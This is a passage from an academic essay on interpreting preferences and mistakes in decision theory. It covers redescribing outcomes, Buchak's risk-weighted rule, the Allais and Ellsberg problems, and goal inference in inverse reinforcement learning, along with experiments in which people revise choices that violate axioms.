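Susan Hurley thought that interpreters need limits of this kind whatever we decide about Hume. In *Natural Reasons* (1989), she argued that we can't work out what someone prefers from rules about how preferences fit together unless there are also substantive limits on what could count as a reason. She drew on Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. Suppose a pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 9. Most of us would say that the pupil was adding two and slipped. But the numbers also fit the rule "add two as far as 8, then add one", and by that rule the pupil made no mistake. No list of numbers, however long, excludes every rule of this sort. We exclude them because we count only some rules as ones a pupil might be following.

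Preferences work in the same way. We can apply the axioms of decision theory to Nora's choices only after deciding which of them were between the same things, and that depends on which differences we think could matter to her. Buchak, citing Hurley, warns that an interpreter with no limits on which differences count can't tell a mistake from a different aim.

Hurley's argument supports some limits but doesn't show how strict they should be. Lewis's Principle of Charity is a fairly loose limit, since it allows Karl to like raw eel if his upbringing explains it. Broome's rule is stricter, because it counts only differences that justify a preference. Interpreting people seems to require only the looser kind of limit. We can understand a man who avoids the number thirteen, even though we don't think the number gives him a reason to.

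### The dispute over risk

Buchak faced the same problem when she defended her own theory, in which a risk function adjusts the weight of good prizes. A defender of ordinary expected utility can reply that people whose choices seem to require a risk function care about the risk itself, so £50 from a safe option and £50 from a gamble are different outcomes to them. Buchak answers that if the interpreter describes outcomes only as sums of money, no utility function fits the choices many people make between Allais's lotteries, but if the interpreter pairs every prize with the option it came from, far too many functions fit.

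Suppose that Nora prefers "theatre if it rains, bus ticket if not" to a certain dinner. We give the dinner a utility of 1, and need only make the gamble worth more than that. Both of these interpretations make it worth 2:

| Credence in rain | Theatre, from the gamble | Bus ticket, from the gamble | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 11 | 2 |

In the first interpretation, Nora expects a dry day and strongly wants the theatre, while in the second she expects rain and strongly wants the bus ticket. Her other choices can't show which interpretation is right, because neither outcome appears in any other option. Buchak calls this belief and desire proliferation.

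Richard Pettigrew tried to escape the dilemma in *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, a blog post from 2014. He pairs each prize with the option it came from, but doesn't let the interpreter choose the utilities of these pairs freely. He starts with the utility of getting the prize for certain and multiplies it by a weight. For a gamble with two prizes, in which the person's credence in the better one is *q* and the risk function is *r*, the weights are

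$$\text{worse prize: } \frac{1-r(q)}{1-q} \qquad\qquad \text{better prize: } \frac{r(q)}{q}$$

When we multiply each weighted utility by its probability and add the results, the denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\big(1-r(q)\big)\,u(\text{worse}) + r(q)\,u(\text{better})$$

This is the value Buchak's theory gives the gamble. So anyone who obeys her axioms also maximises expected utility, with utilities that take account of risk. Pettigrew shows that only one probability function then fits the person's preferences, and only one utility function, apart from the choice of a zero point and unit for the certain prizes.

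That exception matters more than it seems to. Suppose that Nora is cautious and her risk function squares every probability. In a gamble on a fair coin between the theatre and a bus ticket, the worse prize then has a weight of 1.5 and the better prize a weight of 0.5. Here are two utility scales for her that differ only in their zero point:

| | Bus ticket for certain | Bus ticket from the gamble | Theatre for certain | Theatre from the gamble | Value of the gamble |
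|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Second scale | −2 | −3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

On both scales, the gamble is one unit better than a certain bus ticket and three units worse than the theatre, so both give Nora the same preferences among these options. But on the first scale she likes a bus ticket more when it comes from the gamble, and on the second she likes it less. Pettigrew explains that a cautious person might like it more because she knows the gamble also gave her a chance of something better. This explanation fits only the first scale, but Nora's preferences fit both equally well. Pettigrew's restriction therefore lets the interpreter settle on one set of credences for Nora, but not on how she feels about winning a bus ticket as opposed to being given one.

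Pettigrew reports another objection from Buchak. She thinks that decision theory describes how people choose means to their ends, so utility should belong to the ends, and "£50 from the gamble" mixes an end with a means. Pettigrew replies that people reasonably care about how things come about. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which you must either shoot one prisoner or let a firing squad shoot him along with eleven others. You might hesitate because his death seems worse to you if you kill him than if the squad does. Pettigrew admits that Buchak could restrict such concerns to moral cases, but sees no reason why she should.

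His reply shows that someone *could* care about the source of their £50. An interpreter needs to know whether Nora does, and can't work this out mathematically, because the same preferences fit either a special attitude to risk or a special kind of prize.

### Sen, Allais and Ellsberg

Baccelli and Mongin think that none of the three rules fixes the main faults of redescription. They find that redescription, as a defence of the axioms as standards of rational choice, is often incomplete, ignores theories that economists have already worked out, and protects the axioms only trivially. They recommend developing each redescription properly with the tools of decision theory and seeing whether it still works. They reach a different verdict on each of three famous problems.

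They reach a mixed verdict on Sen's examples. For the cake, they use a theory by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura in which a norm forbids some options on each menu. With three slices on the plate, the guest may take the medium one, but with only two, good manners forbid it. If we restate contraction consistency to cover only permitted options, the guest satisfies it. But this is because the medium slice isn't permitted on the smaller menu, so the axiom doesn't apply.

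The case of the woman who turns down tea when her acquaintance also offers cocaine is similar. In another of Bossert's theories, accepting the first invitation could mean having tea in a house with cocaine or in one without, and she learns which from the second invitation. The options on the two menus are therefore different, so the axiom again does not apply. Baccelli and Mongin would have liked the axiom to *imply* her second choice, given her first.

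It doesn't matter much to an interpreter whether contraction consistency helps predict the guest's choices, as long as the motive does. We can predict what the guest will do with four slices or five if we know that the guest takes the second-largest slice, but not if we know only that the guest prefers the medium slice when there are three.

Baccelli and Mongin conclude that redescription fails for the Allais paradox, since regret doesn't produce Allais's choices and disappointment doesn't save the sure-thing principle.

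The most successful case is a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In Baccelli and Mongin's version, an urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. Someone draws a ball. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think red more likely than black. The second suggests that

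$$p(\text{black}) + p(\text{yellow}) > p(\text{red}) + p(\text{yellow})$$

and so that they think black more likely than red. No credences fit both. Ellsberg's explanation was that people prefer bets with known odds. The chance of red is exactly 1/3 and the chance of "black or yellow" exactly 2/3, but the chances of the other two depend on what is in the urn.

Baccelli and Mongin redescribe the states of the world instead of the prizes. They separate the question of which colours are in the urn from the question of which ball comes out. Suppose the person gives credence 1/4 to both unknown balls being black, 1/4 to both being yellow and 1/2 to one of each, and thinks each ball is equally likely to come out. The table shows the chance of winning each bet in each case.

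| Bet | Both black | One of each | Both yellow | Average | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.49 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.82 |

If the person averages the chances, red is as good a bet as black, and the two double bets are equally good. Under what economists call second-order expected utility, the person works out the bet's expected utility for each possible urn, applies a curved function such as the square root to each result, and then averages over the urns. This penalises bets whose chances vary from one urn to another, so red now beats black, and "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow", as Ellsberg said.

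Baccelli and Mongin are fairly satisfied with this, because the choices follow from the theory and the sure-thing principle still constrains them at each of the two stages. But the prizes are still just money. The explanation comes from a fuller account of what the person is uncertain about and a new rule for combining the numbers, so the case gives little support to splitting outcomes.

### Finer outcomes or coarser ones?

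Schwarz rejects the charge that redescription is unsystematic. One systematic method is to treat each outcome as a complete possible world, including everything that would be true if the person took the option. Another, which he takes from Lewis, is to treat two worlds as the same outcome when the person values them equally. With either method, outcomes include everything the person cares about, however odd. He has little interest in the economists' special theories of politeness or regret, since each allows for only a few kinds of goal.

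This is a good answer if we want a general account of how goals, beliefs and actions are connected, but it doesn't help an interpreter choose between the Nora who longs for the theatre and the Nora who longs for the bus ticket. Complete worlds divide outcomes as finely as possible, so using them leads to Buchak's proliferation. We could group worlds by how much Nora values them, but only after finding out what she values.

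Filipović reaches the opposite conclusion, although his subject is rationality, not interpretation. He argues that every limit on splitting outcomes fails in one of two ways. If what matters to the person decides which outcomes are different, the same interests settle both the list of outcomes and their ranking, so it is unsurprising that the ranking is consistent. If something else decides, we need another theory of which concerns people should ignore. He gives the example of a version of Maurice who isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly watching it after refusing to climb one. We could say whether feeling silly justifies a preference if we knew whether it makes the outcome worse, but Filipović thinks we can't know that without first deciding whether Maurice is right to care.

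He also argues that dividing outcomes finely removes a standard reason for wanting transitive preferences. Suppose Maurice will pay £1 for any change of plan he prefers. He pays to swap mountaineering for Rome, then Rome for staying at home. When someone offers him mountaineering again, staying at home becomes cowardly, so he pays a third pound and is back where he started. His preferences are transitive if we count staying at home and staying at home after turning down mountaineering as different outcomes, but he has still lost £3. Broome compared this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, and did not think it was evidence that Maurice is irrational. Filipović replies that the trader has used only Maurice's own preferences, without any trick or secret knowledge.

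So Filipović recommends keeping outcomes coarse, as things a person could have whatever else was on offer. "£100, stolen" and "£100, received as a gift" can still be different outcomes, but "home, when mountaineering was on offer" can't be separate from "home". Maurice's preferences are then circular. Filipović accepts that they may still be rational, because he gives up the idea that everyone's preferences must be transitive in every situation. Maurice might sensibly take the first acceptable holiday he is offered and never cycle through his options.

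An interpreter would then be unable to assign utilities to Maurice, since no three numbers fit his preferences among the three holidays. We would also learn less from his choices. If he takes the first acceptable offer and ends up in Rome, we learn that Rome was good enough, but not whether he would rather have stayed at home.

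## Can a mistake be told apart from a different goal?

Once an interpreter limits how finely outcomes may be split, some of Nora's choices will be inconsistent with each other, and the interpreter has to decide why. She may have made a mistake in trying to get what she wanted, or she may have wanted something the interpreter hasn't thought of. Buchak's first objection to unlimited splitting was that it removes this distinction, because every choice then counts as a success.

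### Acting, succeeding and aiming

A defender can reply that to act at all is to maximise expected utility. When Nora sneezes or trips, she isn't acting, so the theory doesn't apply. When she leaves her umbrella at home on purpose, she is doing what she most wants at that moment, given her beliefs. The reply still allows for some mistakes. If she picks up her flatmate's umbrella because she falsely believes it is her own, she still maximises expected utility given that belief.

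Errors of calculation are harder to accommodate. Suppose Nora wants the cheaper of two phone contracts. One costs £11 a month for a year, and the other costs £120 upfront. She does the sum badly and takes the monthly contract, which comes to £132. We would normally say that she believed it was cheaper. But credences that obey the laws of probability assign 1 to anything true in every possible state of the world, and 12 × 11 = 132 is true in all of them. So an interpreter who uses the standard theory can't attribute that false belief to her. If the interpreter must also assume that she maximised expected utility, they can only adjust her desires, and have to say that she was willing to pay £12 extra for monthly payments. When she checks the sum and says "I got that wrong", the interpreter has to treat this as a change of taste. That seems wrong, because Nora wanted to save money all along.

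On Buchak's own view, to act is to *aim* at maximising expected utility, and people can miss what they aim at. Nora, for example, aimed at the cheaper contract but didn't choose it. An interpreter still has to work out which choices are mistakes. Buchak does this by comparing a person's preferences with their ideal counterpart, the nearest set that obeys the axioms. The comparison can identify mistakes only if there are limits on what counts as an outcome. If "the monthly contract, when the other one cost £120" may be an outcome of its own, Nora's actual preferences already obey the axioms, so they are their own ideal counterpart and none of her choices counts as a mistake.

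Buchak thinks people may follow different rules for turning beliefs and desires into choices. If she is right, then even when the outcomes are fixed, someone who seems to be bad at maximising expected utility might be following a different rule correctly.

### Three readings of one pair of choices

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, illustrates this with a version of Allais's lotteries that has prizes in dollars.

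| Lottery | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | – | 100% | – |
| *B* | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| *C* | 89% | 11% | – |
| *D* | 90% | – | 10% |

Suppose that Nora, like many people, chooses *A* over *B* and *D* over *C*. Let the utilities of the three prizes be 0, 1 and 2. *B* then has an expected utility of 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.09, compared with 1 for *A*, and *D* has an expected utility of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for *C*. An interpreter can conclude that Nora chose *A* by mistake, perhaps because the 1% chance of nothing frightened her more than it should have.

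But the interpreter chose those utilities. If $5 million is worth only 1.05 to Nora, *B* is worth 0.995 and *D* is worth 0.105, so she was right to take *A* and should have taken *C* as well. Even an interpreter who is certain that Nora made a mistake can't tell from these two choices which of them was the mistake.

The interpreter could also decide that she made no mistake and wanted to avoid disappointment, as in the earlier redescription of Allais's lotteries. If "nothing, with disappointment" has a utility of −10, *B* has an expected utility of 1.09 − 0.10 = 0.99, slightly less than *A*'s.

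Buchak prefers to leave the outcomes alone and change the rule. Her rule extends the earlier risk-function formula from two prizes to any number. We start with the worst prize and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the adjusted probability of doing at least that well. For prizes $x_1$ to $x_n$, ranked from worst to best, the value is

$$u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(x_i \text{ or better})\big)\,\big(u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\big)$$

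If $r$ leaves every probability as it is, this is expected utility. A cautious person might square them. With *B*, Nora has a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and each step up is worth 1, so the value is

$$0.99^2 \times 1 + 0.10^2 \times 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901$$

*A* is still worth 1, because the square of 1 is 1. *C* is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and *D* is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. So anyone who follows this rule with these utilities will choose *A* and *D*.

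| Reading | *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* | Choices that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of money | 1 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.20 | *A* |
| Expected utility with disappointment | 1 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.20 | None |
| Risk-weighted rule | 1 | 0.9901 | 0.0121 | 0.02 | None |

Not every risk function gives this result. Buchak shows that it must satisfy

$$r(1) - r(0.99) > r(0.11) - r(0.10)$$

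so that going from a 99% chance to certainty matters more than going from 10% to 11%. When Nora squares the probabilities, it matters about nine times as much.

Buchak takes the risk function to reflect how a person weighs the chance of doing very well against the security of not doing badly. She distinguishes this from pessimism, in which someone thinks an event less likely just because it would be good for them. One of her axioms excludes pessimism by requiring a stable ranking of events. If Nora would rather have the better of two prizes depend on rain than on a coin landing heads, she must prefer this whatever the prizes are. For anyone who obeys all the axioms, Buchak can recover one set of credences, one risk function, and utilities fixed except for their zero point and unit. But this uniqueness holds only for people who follow her rule, so it doesn't rule out the interpretation that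 Nora fears disappointment.

The difference matters to a friend who wants to help. If Nora chose *A* in error, the friend should persuade her to choose *B*. If she dreads the thought of having thrown away a million, *A* suits her, though she might be better off dreading it less. If she follows Buchak's rule, she has nothing to correct.

Further choices can sometimes exclude a reading. Someone who prefers $50 to an even chance of $100 may need $50 for a bus ticket and have little use for more. Or they may value every dollar equally and dislike leaving things to chance. Expected utility theory has only the first kind of explanation, in which extra money becomes less valuable the more one has. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin worked out what this implies. Suppose that, however rich she is, Nora would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If the falling value of money explains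 this, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum whatever. Hardly anybody would refuse that. If Nora turns down the small bet and accepts a large one, the interpreter should look for a different explanation of her caution. (An interpreter who may add "the annoyance of losing a bet" to the outcomes can still avoid this conclusion.)

### Any goal fits any behaviour

The trouble with Nora's lotteries is quite general. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this for inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program watches what people do and infers what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a goal and a *planner*. The goal $R$ assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner $p$ is a function that takes a goal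 and returns a policy, which is a complete list of what the person would do in every situation. All the person's skill, bias and confusion belongs to the planner. A planner and a goal together explain a policy $\pi$ if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that for every goal and every policy $\pi$, some planner turns that goal into that policy. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever goal it receives. Suppose Nora takes her umbrella whenever it rains. Her behavior is consistent with wanting to get soaked, or with caring only about collecting stamps, if we also assume that she would take an umbrella in the rain whatever she wanted.

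Letting an interpreter attribute mistakes freely is as dangerous as letting them attribute goals freely, and rules about splitting outcomes don't prevent the problem. In the earlier recipe for making any record of choices rational, the interpreter kept the decision rule and invented goals to fit. Here the interpreter can fix the outcomes and a sensible goal in advance, then attribute whatever errors are needed to explain the choices.

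Armstrong and Mindermann also applied a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 to someone who wants to act on Nora's behalf. Whatever the helper does, there is some goal for which the helper's actions fall short of the best by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. A helper who assumes nothing about Nora's planner can't rule out that this is her goal.

A natural response is that a planner that ignores its goal is an absurd hypothesis, and that we should prefer simpler ones, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then described three ways of explaining any policy, which look like this for Nora on a rainy morning:

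| Reading | Value of taking the umbrella | Value of leaving it | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest value |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the umbrella, whatever she wants |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest value |

In the fully rational reading, her goal is to do exactly what she does in every situation. She has the same goal with its signs reversed in the anti-rational reading, and she always fails at it.

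All three readings are about as simple as an explanation of Nora's behaviour can be. Suppose the shortest program for her complete policy has a million characters. Any planner and goal that explain the policy also give us a program for it, because we can apply the planner to the goal. If the instruction to do so takes 100 characters, no explanation can be shorter than 999,900 characters. But we can write each of the three readings by adding a few lines to the program for the policy, such as "give 1 to whatever this program would do and 0 to everything else", which might bring the total to 1,000,200 characters. So a preference for short programs gives us no good reason to reject any of the three.

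We can do the same to the true explanation, whatever it is. If we reverse the signs of Nora's real goal and have her planner reverse them again before it starts, her behaviour stays the same. This adds only a handful of characters to the explanation, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a Nora who wants to stay dry from one who longs to get wet and always gets it backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann found that taking running time into account doesn't help. Requiring only the goal or only the planner to be simple doesn't help either, because the indifferent reading has the simplest possible goal and the other two have very simple planners.

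### What the theorem leaves open

The proof assumes that the observer already knows Nora's whole policy and how the world responds to her actions, so watching her for longer wouldn't help. The results about simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which steps like reversing a sign take few characters. Someone who already knew the true explanation of Nora could make simplicity favour it by designing a language in which it is a single letter, but an observer who is still looking for the explanation couldn't do this.

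Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured, but did not prove, that the true explanation is *more* complicated than the three readings in the table. One reason they gave was that a true explanation must include a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason was that people disagree about what counts as a bias, including in Allais's problem.

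These reasons are not very strong. Nora's policy is complicated too, because it contains the effects of all her biases. The shortest way to write it down might be to describe the beliefs, goals and habits that produce it. Physicists could explain any history of the universe with an empty beginning and a law that lists everything that happens afterwards, yet nobody thinks this makes simplicity useless in physics. But even if the true explanation is the shortest one, reversing the signs twice makes it only slightly longer. Observing Nora for longer can never increase the true explanation's advantage, because both versions fit everything she will ever do.

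The theorem doesn't imply that people's goals are unknowable. We judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and we often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we must share "normative assumptions", which we didn't get from observing behaviour. Lewis's principles for interpreting Karl are such assumptions, and they exclude interpretations on which Nora wants nothing or gets everything backwards.

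An observer might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob behaves as if his is even better, and she stays in. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she stays in when those chances are good or when they are bad. With a human being, we would first have to find out which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob.

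### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually assume a planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods that economists and computer scientists have developed for this. Both groups assume that people maximise expected reward, but many goals still fit the same behaviour. The assumption can work well in practice. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers want in a route, then recommended routes that were 16% to 24% better by the researchers' measure. Most travellers presumably know roughly how to get where they are going, but when people depart from the assumed planner, how much goes wrong depends on how they depart from it.

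Random slips do little harm. A common assumption is that people choose better options more often but not always, with

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta V(a)}$$

where $V(a)$ is how good option $a$ is for the person and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose. Suppose Nora picks tea over coffee 73% of the time. If $\beta$ is 1, tea is better for her by about 1 unit, and if $\beta$ is 2, by about half a unit. An interpreter who gets $\beta$ wrong will misjudge the scale but still conclude that she prefers tea. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this holds generally for such models.

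Systematic errors are more serious than random ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a short-sighted person on a grid, with one reward nearby and another too far away for the person to consider. The person goes to the nearby reward, and an observer who assumes that people plan well apart from random slips will conclude that the distant one can't be much better. Chan and colleagues found that irrationality sometimes made goals easier to infer, if the observer knew what kind it was. Wrongly assuming near-rational choice harmed the inference of goals far more than the irrationality itself did.

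Even a very small systematic error can matter. Suppose that Nora regularly accepts a treat today in return for a chore tomorrow, and that an interpreter thinks she counts tomorrow's utility at 0.89 of today's. The interpreter could give the treat a utility of 1 and the chore 0, but utilities of 891 and −1,000 would fit her behaviour just as well, because 891 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 1 and the bargain is worth the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the general result that behaviour does not rule out adjustments of this kind, even with the right planner and unlimited data.

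Suppose the interpreter was slightly wrong, and Nora counts tomorrow at 0.90. With utilities of 1 and 0, the bargain is still worth 1. With 891 and −1,000, it is worth −9, so a helper who combined these utilities with her real attitude to time would try to stop her from doing something she likes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that any error in the assumed discount rate, however small, can make the inferred goal almost unrelated to the person's own. So can a slight error about what the person's actions lead to. These results concern what an interpreter can guarantee. An interpreter need not choose 891 and −1,000, and Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the goals under consideration might avoid some of the trouble, as long as the true goal is among them.

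Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also found that a tiny error in the assumed planner can ruin the inference, but their example requires a person who behaves peculiarly in exactly the actions the observer happens to see. They proved that, under a smoothness condition on how behaviour varies with goals, the expected error in the inferred goal is at most proportional to the error in the planner. They then tested this with ten people playing a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft and a program has to infer where the landing pad is. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The program's estimates improved as the researchers changed the assumed planner from a near-perfect pilot to one that flew like these players.

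In that game, the program only had to infer the pad's position, because it was given the fact that the players wanted to land on a pad. Hong and colleagues also assumed that a single goal fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. The experiment is good evidence that a better account of people's errors helps when we already know what sort of thing they want. An interpreter wondering whether Nora fears disappointment or follows an unusual rule doesn't yet know what sort of thing she wants.

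Another approach is to learn how behaviour relates to goals from people whose goals we already know. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a program on examples of behaviour paired with the goals behind them, without telling it how anyone plans. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred goals from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The method works only if the people it is later used on behave in the same ways as those in the examples. To use it on Nora, we would need to know what other people wanted when they made their mistakes, and to assume that Nora makes the same kinds of mistake.

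## What evidence shows that a choice was a mistake?

One way to find out whether Nora made a mistake is to show her what she chose and see whether she stands by it. Leonard Savage is the best-known example of someone who didn't stand by his choices. At a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais gave him a version of the Allais lotteries, and his choices violated his own sure-thing principle. After thinking it over, he changed one of them.

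### Correction on reflection

Savage's version had prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. At first he made the usual choices, taking the certain $500,000 in the first pair and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. Then he listed what each gamble would pay on each of a hundred numbered tickets, and ignored the 89 on which both gambles in a pair paid the same. On the other eleven, both pairs offered the same choice, between $500,000 on every ticket and $2.5 million on ten of them and nothing on the eleventh. Savage found that he preferred the sure $500,000, so he kept his first choice, reversed the second and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

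The list of tickets did not determine which choice Savage should change. Someone who preferred the ten chances in eleven would have kept the second choice and reversed the first. An interpreter can therefore learn from Savage's revision which choice was the mistake, which the two original choices could not show, but only by assuming that his second thoughts reflect what he had wanted all along. He may instead have changed his mind, or cared about obeying an axiom he was about to publish.

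In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They asked 29 people to make two hypothetical choices like Allais's. Those who had broken the axiom then read an argument like Savage's, those who had obeyed it read an argument like Allais's, and everyone chose again. Mongin reports that 17 of the 29 made Allais's choices in the final round. In a second experiment, 39 other people rated the arguments before choosing. Their ratings tended to favour Allais, but their choices clearly fitted expected utility. Slovic and Tversky drew no overall conclusion.

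Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, cite two larger recent studies in which violations again persisted after people read Savage's argument. In one, 147 people made choices for real money. At first, 60 of them violated the sure-thing principle, and 32 of those began to obey it after reading Savage's argument for it. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading the argument for that pattern. Two more switched to the opposite violation, so the number of violators went from 60 to 61. If every revision is a correction, 32 people corrected a mistake by adopting the principle and 31 did so by adopting Allais's pattern. An interpreter who counts only the first group's revisions as corrections needs some reason besides the fact that they changed their choices.

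Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to let people judge for themselves which rules their choices should follow. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and first showed them general rules for choosing between lotteries. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, whose details participants didn't know. For each rule, participants said whether they wanted it to decide for them or would rather choose themselves. One rule was contraction consistency, which the guest with the cake had broken. Others were transitivity, independence (a close relative of the sure-thing principle) and dominance, which forbids taking a lottery when another gives a better chance of beating any given sum. About 85% of participants wanted each rule to decide for them.

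Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people tend to break the rules in them. One question offered three lotteries:

- black, a 20% chance of $10;
- grey, a 40% chance of $6;
- white, a 20% chance of $7.

Another question offered only black and grey. Someone who chose black from the three options and grey from the two had broken contraction consistency. If that person had also asked for the rule, a later screen showed the rule and both choices side by side. The person could change the choices, drop the rule, do some of each, or change nothing. Any original or revised decision could determine the payment.

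| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Contraction consistency | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed their choices and dropped the rule too, or changed their choices and still broke it.)

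Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that the person would not maintain after understanding the rule and what it implies for their choices. By that definition, nearly half of these violations were mistakes. People who asked for a rule did not follow it more often. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who did not ask for it. For independence, the rule at stake in Allais's lotteries, the most common response to a conflict between rule and choice was to change nothing, perhaps because people saw the conflict and accepted it, or because they were tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone at their first chance to revise and 40% at their last, but a difference of that size could be chance.

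### Pressure to look consistent

Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule to test whether people revise because an experimenter has just pointed out that they contradicted themselves. The opposite of transitivity, for example, says that anyone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* should choose *C* over *A*. Only about one person in ten asked for any given opposite. If people only wanted to look consistent, those who did ask for one should have been as ready to change their choices to fit it as they were for the original rules. They changed their choices in 20% of conflicts and dropped the opposite rule in 35%.

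That answers the objection for the six rules taken together, but not for each of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people that focused on independence. When participants' choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices 31% of the time, the same rate as when their choices conflicted with its opposite. Those who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to give up their choices as to give up independence, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. If revision showed what people think when they understand the problem best, we might have expected the careful reasoners to side with independence more often than the others, not less.

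Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data rule by rule, so that people with many violations did not count for more than people with few. Participants were reliably more willing to change their choices to fit a rule than to fit its opposite for only two rules, contraction consistency and transitivity. The researchers then repeated the test for contraction consistency online with 451 new participants. On average, these participants corrected more of their violations of the rule (21%) than of its opposite (7%), but they left most violations unchanged.

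They conclude both that people who break independence reject it and that the rule is so complicated that people can't see they have broken it, even when someone shows them. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because breaking a rule you reject is not a mistake, while breaking one you can't follow is a mistake you can't find by reflecting. The reanalysis also provides little evidence about some rules. Consistency, the rule that you choose the same way when you face the same pair again, did not pass the test, although people corrected 79% of their violations of it. So few people had asked for the opposite rule that there was almost nothing to compare this rate with.

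Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design had favoured the rules, because almost any rule looks sensible next to an absurd opposite. So they left the opposites out, called the rules "choice assistants", and let 237 people review all their choices under each of four rules, whether or not the choices conflicted with the rule. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and obeying it, and intentional if the person ended up not wanting the rule and still breaking it. Of the 240 clear cases, 30% were mistakes and 70% were intentional.

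Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had asked for a rule. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data in the same way, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule, from 73% to 43% for transitivity. Herweg and colleagues' definitions also treat inaction unevenly. Someone who turns a rule down at the start, breaks it and then clicks through the review without changing anything counts as an intentional violator, but nobody counts as having made a mistake unless they change a choice. In 71% of the intentional cases, people had not changed their view of the rule since the beginning. Some of them must have had a settled opinion, but others may just have wanted to finish the experiment.

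Asking for a rule is itself a choice, so an interpreter has to explain it too. Nora might ask for the independence rule because she believes in it, because it saves her a decision, or because she hasn't understood the coloured circles. Nielsen and Rehbeck admit that they can't reliably tell whether someone rejected a rule or misunderstood it. Nora might also endorse the rule with ordinary prizes in mind, then find that she wants to make an exception when she sees Allais's lotteries.

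Ratings of rules have the same difficulty. In 1979 Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked 19 people to choose between lotteries and then rate general rules from 0 to 10. Mongin notes that the average ratings were above 5 even though some of the rules contradicted others, which suggests that people tended to agree with whatever they read. On one group of problems, ten people always chose as expected utility theory requires, yet on average they rated its rules lower than a rule favouring certainty. An interpreter who trusted those ratings over the choices would have to conclude that these ten people obeyed expected utility theory by mistake.

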